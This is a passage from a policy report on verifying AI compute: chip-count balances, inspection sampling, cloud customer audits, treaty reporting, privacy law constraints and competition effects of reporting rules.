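The 5,000 figure comes from Scher and Thiergart, who calculate that a cluster of that size uses about as much power as 5,500 American homes, too little to stand out. Their example is 20 such sites sharing one training run. Even if splitting the work made the run 30% more expensive, a government could afford it.

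The problem is worse for the world as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, so a 5% error would be one million H100-equivalents. To keep the error below 5,000, officials would need a count accurate to 0.025%. Estimates from wafers are far less accurate than that, so the production figure would have to come from the packaging companies' counts of finished chips.

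Better production counts still leave errors in the other items. If these errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the unexplained figure is

√(a² + b² + c² + d²)

where a, b, c and d are the typical errors in the four counts. Suppose the invented figures have errors of 1% for production, 1% for data centres, 10% for transit and stock, and 20% for retired chips. That makes 20,000, 17,000, 20,000 and 4,000 chips, and a combined error of about 33,000. A gap of 80,000 would then be hard to blame on miscounting. A gap of 32,500, enough for one run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, would be no larger than the typical error.

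A rough balance still works well for detecting large diversions. In the Sophgo case, if officials had asked which data centres were running the company's processors and found hardly any, no plausible counting error could have explained millions of missing dies.

### Dates, double counting and serial numbers

All the counts have to describe the same day. If foundries make 150,000 chips a month and their figures run to the end of June, but the data centres' figures stop at the end of April, 300,000 chips will seem to be missing. BIS's foundry reports don't follow calendar quarters, so they wouldn't line up with cloud reports for calendar half-years.

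Counting a chip twice is worse than leaving it out, because a double count can hide a real gap. If a neocloud and a larger cloud company that rents from it both declared the same 50,000 chips, the unexplained total in the example would fall from 80,000 to 30,000. One way to prevent this is to have only the building's operator declare the chips, and only the company that deals with the final customer declare their use.

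Serial numbers would help with both problems. Officials could check the factory's list of finished chips against the list of declared chips and look for missing serial numbers, instead of subtracting one large total from another. They could also see when two data centres declare the same number. Labels are easy to copy, but advanced AI chips also contain a unique cryptographic key, which a working chip can use to prove its identity.

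The declared chips also have to be where their owner says they are. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to look for a random sample of them. If a share p of a large site's chips is missing, the chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one missing chip is about

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 5% of the declared chips are missing, inspectors who check a sample of 60 have a 95% chance of finding the problem. If 1% are missing, which would be 500 chips at a site that declares 50,000, they need to check about 300 for the same chance. Sampling therefore takes much less work than a full count. The factory's list still matters because sampling can't find a chip that nobody declared.

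### Auditing what each customer receives

A chip's location does not show who is using it. Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits" to establish how much computing each cloud customer receives. They wrote before the November 2026 rule and had in mind a possible chip export condition that would limit how much computing a foreign cloud provider could supply to non-US customers.

The provider would gather its allocation logs, which show which machines each customer had and when, along with its billing records and any readings of utilisation or power. It would use these to calculate each customer's total FLOP by compute accounting, assuming a default utilisation where it had no measurement. It would then add up the jobs and compare the result with the chip-hours it had billed. Twice a year, it would send the totals and supporting records to BIS or a BIS-accredited auditor.

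Comparing usage with bills would catch arithmetic mistakes, but not a customer whom the provider had left out of both. A stricter check would start from the number of chips in the building. Suppose a provider has 50,000 H100s, which gives it 219 million chip-hours over half a year. If customers' bills account for 180 million, the provider's own work for 20 million, and idle time and repairs for 10 million, 9 million remain unexplained. That is 4% of the total, but at 40% utilisation it amounts to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for extra duties.

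Scher and Thiergart describe a similar test for an international agreement, in which the operator would have to show that its unverified chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run. The test depends on the chip balance, because an operator that hides 5,000 chips also hides their chip-hours.

Avellar and Grunewald's audits would need a change to fit the November rule. The audits measure the total work a customer's chips did over six months, while the rule limits the computing capacity available at a data centre. A Chinese company that used 700 H100s for a year would be within the limit and one that used 800 for a day would exceed it, but an audit based on FLOP would show the first company doing hundreds of times more computing. The audit would also have to record the largest number of chips that restricted-country customers could use at once.

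The audits are also weak against customers who divide their work among several providers. Avellar and Grunewald think the audits would probably need a platform on which providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud, though antitrust law could restrict what competitors exchange. They also accept that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need much computing. They rate the audits' effectiveness as "medium", meaning that a sophisticated company or government could find a way around them. The rating is their own judgment, and nobody has tested it.

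Avellar and Grunewald give no price for the audits. They consider direct cost, the burden on companies and the complexity for BIS, but don't model any of them. As a rough illustration, if each audit took three people two weeks and 100 providers each had two audits a year, the work would take 6,000 working days a year, or about 27 full-time auditors. To limit the intrusion, they would audit only customers in high-risk places who use more than a certain number of chip-hours in a quarter, but they don't specify the number.

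BIS may not be able to do the work itself. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald expect it to remain short of resources even if Congress approves the request. They would therefore rely heavily on private auditors, but the system for accrediting them does not exist yet.

A cheaper way to combine records would be to use documents that BIS can already obtain. Exporters would upload their customer checks to an online platform, which would compare them with export licences and shipment filings. The platform would flag any customer who had received enough chips to require a check but had no check on file. This would catch careless exporters and some dishonest ones, but it would not track chips that a foreign buyer resold.

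### Reporting under an international agreement

A national agency can order companies to report to it, but under a treaty governments report to one another, and a government may itself want to hide chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for this situation in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 2023 US threshold.

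| | Scher and Thiergart | Scher and colleagues' draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Countries, with data-centre operators registering the chips they own | Each government, for every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
| How often | A registry that countries keep up to date | Within 120 days, then at least every 90 days; also 14 days before moving any AI chips |
| Who inspects | International inspectors, who check random samples and may install cameras | National authorities, with inspectors from other member countries |
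| New chips | Custody records starting at fewer than 20 factories | Monitoring from the making of logic and memory chips to installation |
| Chips already sold | Owners' declarations, backed by intelligence work and whistleblowers | Several years of sales records, backed by inspections and intelligence work |

The draft agreement sets a very low cluster limit of sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that this many chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Each government's register would list the type, number, location and network connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, which would stop owners from passing off working chips as scrap. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

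Governments would find the largest clusters first. The deadlines closely follow the time each cluster would need to reach the training limit, assuming 50% utilisation at 8-bit precision.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for finding clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
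| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

It is unclear whether governments could meet these deadlines. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a cluster of 10,000, but expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They are unsure about a cluster of 1,000, which could finish a prohibited run in under two weeks.

National authorities would rely heavily on old sales records, collecting several years of them from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They would then compare the buyers with the declared clusters. Foreign inspectors would check only samples of the sales data. Scher and colleagues argue that even a secret government project has probably bought chips through traceable channels at some point.

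Sampling protects business secrets, but it tests only the entries in the records, and a government could order a company to remove some before the inspectors arrive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also raises this possibility. According to the paper, a census of existing chips would probably reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies own most of them, but it is doubtful that anyone could prove that no secret government data centre exists.

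Of the two leading countries, the United States could also check more without the other's help. American officials could compare China's declarations with Nvidia's full sales records, but they would need China's help to see Huawei's. Chinese inspectors would need American cooperation to check almost everything in the United States.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that factories and chip suppliers report their own production and sales to an international body. Inspectors would make regular and surprise visits, and compare these reports with factory logs, customs papers, and cloud companies' records of what they had bought and installed. This proposal comes closest to the balance described above. It would also make a false declaration harder to maintain, because the factory, the customs office and the cloud company may be in three different countries.

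If one government controls the foundry, sales and cloud records, they could agree and still be false. Baker and colleagues would add whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. These require little new technology, but it is unclear how well they work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

### How much the records miss

Some of the gaps in these records are large, and others have no reliable estimate. The gaps overlap, so the figures in the table should not be added together.

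| Gap | Rough size | What would narrow it most |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that use their own data centres | About 3.2 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 | A chip register that covers every owner |
| Use spread over several providers | Unknown | Combined usage totals for each customer |
| Resellers | Unknown | A register that owners update at each resale |
| Chips sold before reporting began | About 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 | A census based on old sales records |
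| Chips smuggled into China | 100,000 to 1 million H100s | Location checks and inspections |
| Chips made in China | Probably less than 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Chinese participation |

The figure for developers' own data centres is the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. It is slightly too high, because Meta rents some of its chips. Reports that cover only outside customers would still miss about half the computing power that the five leading developers use. Ansari lists this gap as a limit of cloud billing records, and adds that they cannot combine one customer's use across providers. He also points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' own figures for training computation, without an independent technical way to check them.

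Customers who spread work over several providers often have innocent reasons. OpenAI has at least three providers, so a report from any one of them would understate its total use. No one seems to have estimated how many customers split their work to avoid attention.

Resellers are hard to measure because there are so many. Nvidia's chips pass through a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, and then through many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracking every chip's paperwork through this network isn't feasible.

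The stock of old chips may be one of the easiest gaps to narrow, even though it looks like the biggest. The inventory records of the five largest US hyperscalers would alone cover about 14 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents. The remaining 6 million would take much longer to account for, but the gap should shrink as owners replace old chips, typically after a few years.

Scher and colleagues give no source for their smuggling estimate, and its upper end is ten times its lower end. Even a million smuggled H100s would be only 5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, the same as the counting error in the first example. A worldwide balance with that error could miss all of the smuggling.

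The estimate for chips made in China is only an upper limit, because it uses Epoch AI's figure for all chips owned by Chinese companies except smuggled ones. That figure includes many chips bought legally from American companies, so the domestic total was presumably much lower.

### What it would cost to narrow the gaps

A shared register would help with the most gaps, because it could cover developers' own chips, resales and old stock. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS keep one listing each chip's serial number and owner. The main obstacle is probably getting foreign companies and governments to cooperate, rather than the cost of a database, since the register would miss resales abroad unless they reported them.

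Inspections check whether the register is accurate. They are effective but expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports. BIS's existing records also give inspectors a poor basis for comparison, because they show how many chips BIS has allowed a buyer to receive over the years, not how many are in the building today. Operators with a BIS approval called Data Center Validated End User status already keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and BIS could extend that duty to others.

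In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, allegedly using dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors. Checking that a chip works and verifying its identity with its built-in key would make such a deception much harder.

Officials could also ask the owner to send them a few chips. BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a US embassy or a similar office. The disruption should be small, because operators already replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, they replaced about 0.45% a year. BIS would need secure storage and trained staff at each office, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

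Location checks are the only measure here with a published cost estimate. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The running cost would be at most $2.50 per chip a year if spread over five million chips, compared with a price of roughly $31,000 for an H100 in 2025.

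Nvidia is developing a version of this technology, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The checks work only after a chip is installed and connected, so they can't track it through a warehouse or a port. A capable owner may also be able to interfere with the timing. The checks would do little about chips already smuggled, because their owners can decline to install the required software update.

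## Privacy and confidentiality of customers

A register of chip owners or an audit of cloud accounts would also reveal much about customers to a government. People want to protect their personal data and companies their business secrets, while foreign governments may want to keep the work of their ministries, universities and laboratories from Washington. A single report can affect all three groups, but mostly through different data fields.

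### What each field reveals

| Field | Individuals | Companies | Foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' and directors' names, birth dates and home addresses | Personal data | Private investors | Officials with a role in the company |
| Payment details | Personal data, if a person pays | Bank and source of funds | Which ministry pays |
| Network addresses and login times | Roughly where and when someone worked | Location of offices | Location of government sites |
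| Number of chips, dates and total FLOP | Almost nothing | Likely size and timing of the next model | Scale of a national project |
| Security practices | Nothing | Weak points a thief could use | The same, for a state laboratory |

A report meant only to give early notice of a training run would contain almost no personal data but would be commercially sensitive. Enforcing export controls requires personal data, because it depends on knowing who the owners are.

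US officials commit a crime if they disclose confidential business information without authority, but that doesn't stop others from stealing it. In 2023, hackers based in China got into the email account of the Commerce Secretary, whose department would have received the reports on AI training proposed in 2024.

Foreign governments are exposed because American companies run much of the computing outside the United States. US companies operated 56% by value of the non-US data centre projects that Richardson and colleagues found to have a reported AI use. The researchers also note that both the United States and China have laws that can make their companies hand over data stored abroad.

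### The US Constitution

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, but people lose most of its protection for information they give to a company. Under this "third-party doctrine", the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that a bank customer could not object when investigators obtained his records from the bank. A cloud customer would therefore have a weak constitutional claim to keep its invoices and chip-hours private.

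*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records, nearly 13,000 points, without a warrant. The Court ruled 5–4 that they generally needed one, because the records gave a detailed picture of his movements and he had not really chosen to share them. The Court left *Miller* in place and said it was not considering collection for national security.

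A company's quarterly FLOP total is much more like a bank statement than a record of someone's movements. Login records, which a report on a training run doesn't need, are more sensitive. The January 2024 proposal would have required providers to keep the network address, date and time of each login by a foreign customer, and two years of these records could show roughly where an engineer lived and travelled.

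*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) protects the business that holds the records. The city required hotels to record guests' names, vehicles and means of payment and to show the records to any police officer who asked. Police could arrest an owner who refused. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule because owners could not have a neutral official review a demand before they faced a penalty. The owners did not dispute the duty to keep the records. A cloud rule that let BIS search customer files on the spot would probably have the same defect, while one that let providers contest a subpoena would not.

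The closest precedent for regular reports is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld banks' duty to report large cash transactions. Courts would probably uphold a requirement to file short reports on customers above a high threshold for similar reasons.

### The Stored Communications Act

The bigger obstacle in US law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which prohibits companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. It makes exceptions for consent and for emergencies that threaten life.

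The January 2024 proposal would have required cloud providers to do that within 15 days of learning of a large foreign training run. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, point out that the Act's definition of a remote computing service closely matches the proposal's definition of infrastructure as a service. Salgado had been Google's director of law enforcement and information security, and Litt had been the chief lawyer for the US intelligence agencies. Commerce had relied on a 1970s emergency-powers law, but they argue that this general law does not override the Act, which is later and more specific. The proposal did not mention the conflict.

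The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, made the same objection in its comments on the proposal. CDT (2024) wanted Commerce to drop the training reports or limit them to companies the Act doesn't cover. It noted that a subpoena is enough to obtain a customer's name, address and means of payment, but that network addresses may require a court order.

A provider could tell BIS that an unnamed customer had passed the threshold, and BIS could then subpoena the name. This would keep much of the scheme and be manageable with a few hundred large customers, though a court might decide that even the first notice disclosed a customer record. Providers could instead write consent to reporting into their largest contracts. But CDT says the consent exception doesn't apply to the proposal, and a court might doubt that a customer had freely agreed to a clause the government required.

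Congress could also add an exception to the Act, but that may take a long time. McCutcheon (2024) notes that a decade of attempts to reform the Act had failed, and argues that some of its provisions are unconstitutional.

The Act is much less of an obstacle to the reporting rules now in force. A foundry doesn't rent out storage or processing, so the Act doesn't cover its reports on chip designers. Under the November 2026 rule, the Osaka data centre in the earlier example gives information about its customers to a server maker, and BIS can request that information from the server maker. The Act restricts what a provider gives to a government but generally lets it share customer records, though not the contents of files, with another company. The November rule therefore appears to avoid the conflict by sending the data through a private company.

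Law firms differ on who sends BIS the monthly reports on chips shipped to US-owned recipients in the five newly restricted countries. Morrison Foerster names the exporter or other party making the transfer, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names the recipient. This disagreement makes little difference under the Stored Communications Act because the reports describe the chips, not the people who rent them.

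### European law and the CLOUD Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people rather than companies, so it covers the birth date and home address of a French company's founder but not the company's chip count. Any company that collects such personal data needs a legal basis for doing so and a second one for sending the data outside the EU. A US legal duty is not enough by itself. Under Article 48, a foreign government's order justifies the transfer only if it rests on an international agreement. Otherwise, the company needs another valid ground.

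CDT argued that keeping customer records for two years after an account closes conflicts with the GDPR, which often requires companies to delete data they no longer use. But EU law makes banks keep customer records for five years to fight money laundering, so the two-year period is probably less of a problem than the lack of a European law requiring cloud providers to keep the records.

European governments have had a similar dispute with Washington over the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires US providers to produce data they control even if it is stored abroad. In 2019, the EU's data protection authorities concluded that a US warrant would rarely justify transferring personal data without a supporting international agreement. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, recalled the political backlash in France and expected cloud customer checks to revive it.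 A group of French AI experts had already warned President Macron that the US plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance".

Investigators can use the CLOUD Act to demand the contents of emails and files, but they need legal process for a particular case. The training reports would have contained much less, but providers would have sent them automatically, including about customers who were not suspected of anything. Automatic reports could be worse than CLOUD Act demands for a foreign government that wants to keep a national AI project private.

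### The SWIFT precedent

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed copies of these messages from SWIFT's data centre in Virginia, which also stored messages between European banks. Treasury issued the subpoenas under the same emergency-powers law that Commerce relied on in January 2024. SWIFT couldn't pick out single messages, so it handed over large batches, which Treasury analysts searched for terrorism suspects.

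The New York Times revealed the programme in June 2006. Later that year, European data protection authorities found that SWIFT had broken European law. SWIFT opened a data centre in Switzerland and stopped storing messages sent within Europe in the United States, so the Treasury needed European consent to keep receiving them. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 but approved a second in July.

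Under that agreement, the EU police agency Europol checks each American request. The Treasury may search the data only in terrorism cases and must delete unused messages within five years. European overseers can block a search. In 2011, Europol's data protection supervisors found that the early written requests were too vague to check properly.

The agreement suggests that European governments will accept American access to sensitive records if they have some control over it. But reaching it took almost nine years and a public scandal, and SWIFT, as a European company, could put the data out of Washington's reach by moving it. A US cloud provider remains under US law wherever its machines are, so a customer who objects has to find a different provider.

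### What the 2024 commenters said

Apart from the conflict with the Stored Communications Act, the most common privacy complaint was about the number of people affected. Although the proposal required providers to verify only foreign customers, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, argued that providers would have to verify everyone to be sure who is foreign.

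CDT pointed out that, because foreigners can get US driving licences, a cautious provider might ask American customers for a passport or a green card and keep a copy in case of an audit. CDT worried particularly about journalists and dissidents, and asked Commerce to make providers destroy the documents promptly after checking them. Providers would lose little by doing so, since they could still record who made the check and when.

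Several groups warned about the collections of data that the proposed rule would create. According to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), hackers and governments would try to obtain them. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) added that other governments could copy the rule and use it against dissidents, journalists and human rights workers. It also noted that the Justice Department was then trying to keep bulk data on Americans away from foreign adversaries.

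Cloud companies also worried about losing customers. Amazon Web Services said the rule could drive customers to foreign providers, according to *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (Friedman, 2024). Trade groups wrote in a joint letter that reports on large AI models would "undermine trust" in US providers (CCIA, 2024). These companies were not neutral, since they would have had to pay for the checks, but CDT supported the rule's aim and still raised many of the same concerns.

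Many of them also cited a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which found in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers and could cause friction with allies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a "risk-based, privacy-conscious approach" instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes work on programmes to detect and deter abuse. Providers with such programmes could be exempt from the customer checks. The programmes make sense against hacking, since an attack leaves traces that a provider can look for, but they would not find a training run, which harms nobody while it is happening.

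Commerce never finalised the rule, so it never had to answer these comments. Allison and Triolo suggested officials could reply that the reports were narrowly targeted and would at first concern only a handful of foreign companies. They added that most leading AI developers in allied democracies had already agreed to share information about training voluntarily. These points answer the complaint about the training reports, but not the one about identity checks on all customers. The software trade group BSA asked Commerce to consider separating the AI rules from the cyber rules, which would have let officials keep the training reports without identity checks on every small customer.

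### Are only very large customers affected?

Heim and colleagues argue that focusing on the most advanced AI limits oversight to a small group of customers. This is the main answer to privacy objections, but it holds only if the reporting threshold stays high, providers can find large customers without identifying everyone else, and governments do not use the data for other purposes.

The 2024 training report had a high threshold. CDT feared that the phrase "potential capabilities" would cover almost any large model, but the temporary conditions also required more than 10^26 operations. However, Commerce planned to set the permanent conditions in a notice, which it could publish without asking for public comment, as the Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained. The November 2026 limit of about 758 H100s is far lower. The two rules have different aims, but a customer told in 2024 that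 only the largest users would be affected would have had reason to feel misled.

Cloud providers can identify large users from billing records and ask only those customers to name their owners. They have to check every customer only if the reporting rule depends on something those records don't show, such as nationality.

The November rule depends on such a fact. It counts restricted-country customers together, so 38 of them with 20 H100s each would exceed the limit. According to Holland & Knight, the ownership checks cover "any data center customers", with no minimum size. BIS could exempt customers with, for example, fewer than eight chips. A banned company could then avoid the checks by opening many small accounts, though providers might notice if those accounts shared a payment method or were used for the same job.

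Other uses of the reports are hard to rule out. Allison and Triolo saw the 2024 proposal as an attempt to address foreign hacking, Chinese evasion of chip controls and the risks of advanced AI together. The proposal also included "special measures" that could force a provider to close a customer's account, so a report filed for safety reasons could have helped officials cut off the company it described. The Privacy Act of 1974, which limits how federal agencies share personal records, mainly protects US citizens and permanent residents, so it would have done little for the foreign customers in these reports.

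The argument is therefore strong for a training report with a high threshold, as long as the threshold is hard to lower. It fails for the identity checks in the January 2024 proposal and the ownership checks in the November 2026 rule, which both apply to small customers.

### Safeguards and what they cost

A high reporting threshold is the simplest safeguard because it keeps small customers out of the reports. However, it also leaves out the few small customers who are training a dangerous specialised model or renting chips for a banned company. Writing the threshold into law would make it harder to lower, but also harder to adjust as training methods improve.

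Another option is to leave the records with the provider until BIS makes a lawful request. This fits the Stored Communications Act and resembles FinCEN's requests to banks. US investigators can also tell a provider to preserve a named customer's records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a subpoena or court order. This approach gives no early notice of a training run, because officials must already know whom to ask about. Storing the records also creates a privacy risk. In 2014, the EU's highest court struck down a law that made telecoms companies store records on all their users, though it has since been more lenient about basic identity details than about usage logs.

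Limits on use would, for example, let BIS consult a report for export controls but not for tax or immigration cases. Two governments have run such a system for years under the SWIFT agreement. However, officials may have to ignore evidence of another crime, and outsiders need enough access to check that they do. A limit that the agency sets for itself is weaker because the agency can remove it.

Aggregate reports would give only totals, such as the number of H100s that foreign customers rent in each country. Statistical agencies have long published business figures this way. But a total that covers very few companies can reveal what each one has. If two developers in Norway rent 130,000 chips in total, the one renting 100,000 can work out that the other rents 30,000. Agencies usually withhold such totals, but the largest AI developers are few almost everywhere. BIS also couldn't tell from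 a total whom to investigate.

Allison and Triolo propose a safeguard to address foreign governments' concerns. Developers would report to their own government, which would share selected facts with other governments under agreed criteria, and US cloud companies would confirm only that a developer had filed its report. US tax law already uses a similar arrangement, in which banks in many countries report Americans' accounts to the local tax authority, which passes the information to the US government. For AI, the arrangement would be only as reliable as the government that receives the first report, and it would not cover developers in countries that did not join.

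### Proving a total without showing its parts

Cryptography could let a provider prove a total while keeping each customer's figure secret. For each customer, the provider publishes a "commitment", a number that works like a sealed envelope:

C = g^m × h^r

Here m is the customer's chip-hours, r is a random number that hides m, and g and h are public values in a system where reversing the calculation is impractical. Multiplying the commitments adds their exponents. The provider then reveals only the sum of the m values and the sum of the r values, and anyone can check that they match the product. An extra proof shows that no m is negative, which stops the provider from lowering the total with a false entry.

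In the earlier example of a provider with 50,000 H100s, an auditor could use this to confirm that customers used 180 million chip-hours in half a year, without learning how much any one customer used.

A related method adds up one customer's use across several providers. Suppose a developer rents 40,000 chips from provider A, 30,000 from B and 20,000 from C. Each pair of providers agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its figure and the other subtracts. If A and B choose 610,000, A and C choose 130,000, and B and C choose 250,000, the government receives

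| Provider | Calculation | Figure sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 + 610,000 + 130,000 | 780,000 |
| B | 30,000 − 610,000 + 250,000 | −330,000 |
| C | 20,000 − 130,000 − 250,000 | −360,000 |

The figures add up to 90,000, the developer's true total, but none shows what any one provider supplied. This could help with customers who split their work among providers. The providers would still have to agree that their three accounts belonged to the same company, which requires good identity checks.

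Both techniques work outside AI. The cryptocurrency Monero uses commitments to hide payment amounts, and in 2016 dozens of Boston employers used a related method to pool pay data for a study of the gender pay gap without revealing their own figures. No one appears to have tried either technique on cloud providers' records for a regulator, and Heim and colleagues list privacy-preserving verification among the problems that still need research.

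The mathematics can't show that the original figures were true. A provider that enters 10,000 chips instead of 40,000 can produce a valid proof of the wrong total, so an inspector would still need to check the total against meter readings or chip counts. The total also can't be used to find out who owns a customer.

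## Effects on competition

To check a customer's owners or plans, a cloud provider or foundry has to ask the customer about them, and the two may be competitors. Google rents chips to Anthropic while its DeepMind division builds rival models. Samsung makes chips for other designers and also sells its own. Reporting rules can therefore change who wins business, even if the government handles every report properly.

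### Clouds and foundries that compete with their customers

In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that enforce competition law, ordered the cloud providers Microsoft, Amazon and Google and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. According to the resulting FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the three cloud providers had invested more than $20 billion in the two developers and were also building their own models.

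At least one cloud provider could see how many customers its partner AI developer had, and at least one tracked a partner's revenue weekly. At least one contract required the developer to share this kind of data. In internal documents, one provider described its partnership as a "crystal ball" that showed what infrastructure AI would need for years ahead.

Cloud providers also learn about developers they haven't invested in. All three run services that let customers choose among many companies' models. FTC staff found that at least one provider tracked how often customers used its own models compared with other companies' models, and used the figures to make business decisions.

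Most of this information comes from investment contracts and sales platforms, so cloud providers would have it without any reporting rule. They also know from billing how many chips each customer rents. A reporting rule could also give them customers' plans, such as the training dates that the January 2024 proposal asked for. A provider with a competing model could use those dates to time its own launch.

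A rule that covers only outside customers would also treat competitors unequally, since Google would have to report Anthropic's training runs but not DeepMind's.

The FTC study is good evidence of what cloud providers can learn, but not of harm. FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and said judging the effect on competition would take facts they hadn't gathered. The companies' evidence ends in September 2024, when Microsoft was still publicly OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was also renting from Oracle and CoreWeave, so no single provider could see all of its use. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, considers the study's significance uncertain because the Trump administration appears to be changing the FTC's priorities.

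A developer that distrusts its cloud provider can leave, but only slowly. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later.

Some foundries have a similar conflict, because Samsung and Intel design their own chips as well as manufacturing them for others. TSMC doesn't sell chips of its own design, which is one reason competing designers trust it with their layouts. An authorised designer's refusal to answer questions about users counts as a warning sign under the January 2025 foundry rule, so a designer that uses Samsung may have to tell a competitor who its customers are. Few leading AI designers face this problem today, since TSMC holds more than 70% of foundry revenue, but the rule gives them another reason to stay with TSMC.

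The November 2026 rule creates another conflict further down the chain, because a supplier has to find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers. In the earlier example, the Osaka operator might give its customers' names to the server maker, which could then try to sell machines directly to the largest of them. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), suppliers and operators will probably ask about their customers' customers as well, and may have to amend existing contracts to do so.

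### The 2021 request for chip data

During the chip shortage of 2021, the Commerce Department sent a questionnaire to companies throughout the semiconductor supply chain. It asked chipmakers about their inventories, order backlogs and delivery times, as well as each product's top three customers and the share of sales that went to each. Answers were voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she might compel companies to answer if they didn't cooperate.

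TSMC answered by the November deadline but said it had disclosed no customer-specific data. Samsung also answered but left out information about its customers, according to South Korean newspapers. Both companies had good reasons to withhold this information. A foundry's customers often compete for the same production capacity, and a customer's share of that capacity reveals how many products it expects to sell. Foundries also typically promise their customers confidentiality.

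The Commerce Department was able to identify a chip shortage without customers' names. In January 2022, it reported that chip buyers' median inventory had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five days in 2021. For enforcing export controls, however, customers' names are the most important information a foundry can report.

US law protects confidential filings fairly well. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, exempts confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), holding that a company doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, at least if it normally keeps the information private and the government has promised to do the same. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 goes further for licence applications and required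 reports, which the Commerce Department must withhold from the public unless the Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Congressional committees can still obtain them.

Keeping business information confidential can depend on following the right procedure. In its notice on the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells companies that send confidential comments to mark each confidential page, explain the legal basis for secrecy and supply a public version. It will publish any electronic comment whose file name lacks the right prefix. A small cloud provider whose comment names the customers it is losing could therefore make those names public by mistake.

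Secrecy laws also don't protect foundries from a government that has its own interest in the market. In August 2025, the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, which competes with TSMC and Samsung for foundry customers. The Commerce Department, which negotiated the deal, also receives the foundries' reports. Nobody has shown that officials passed any information from those reports to Intel, but foreign foundries now have more reason to worry about this than they did in 2021.

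### What the checks cost a large and a small company

BIS has estimated the time needed to comply with its reporting rules at less than 14 minutes per submission for foundries and 5,000 hours a year in total for the quarterly notices it proposed in September 2024. If 15 companies filed those notices, the most that BIS expected, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time. That is a negligible burden for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

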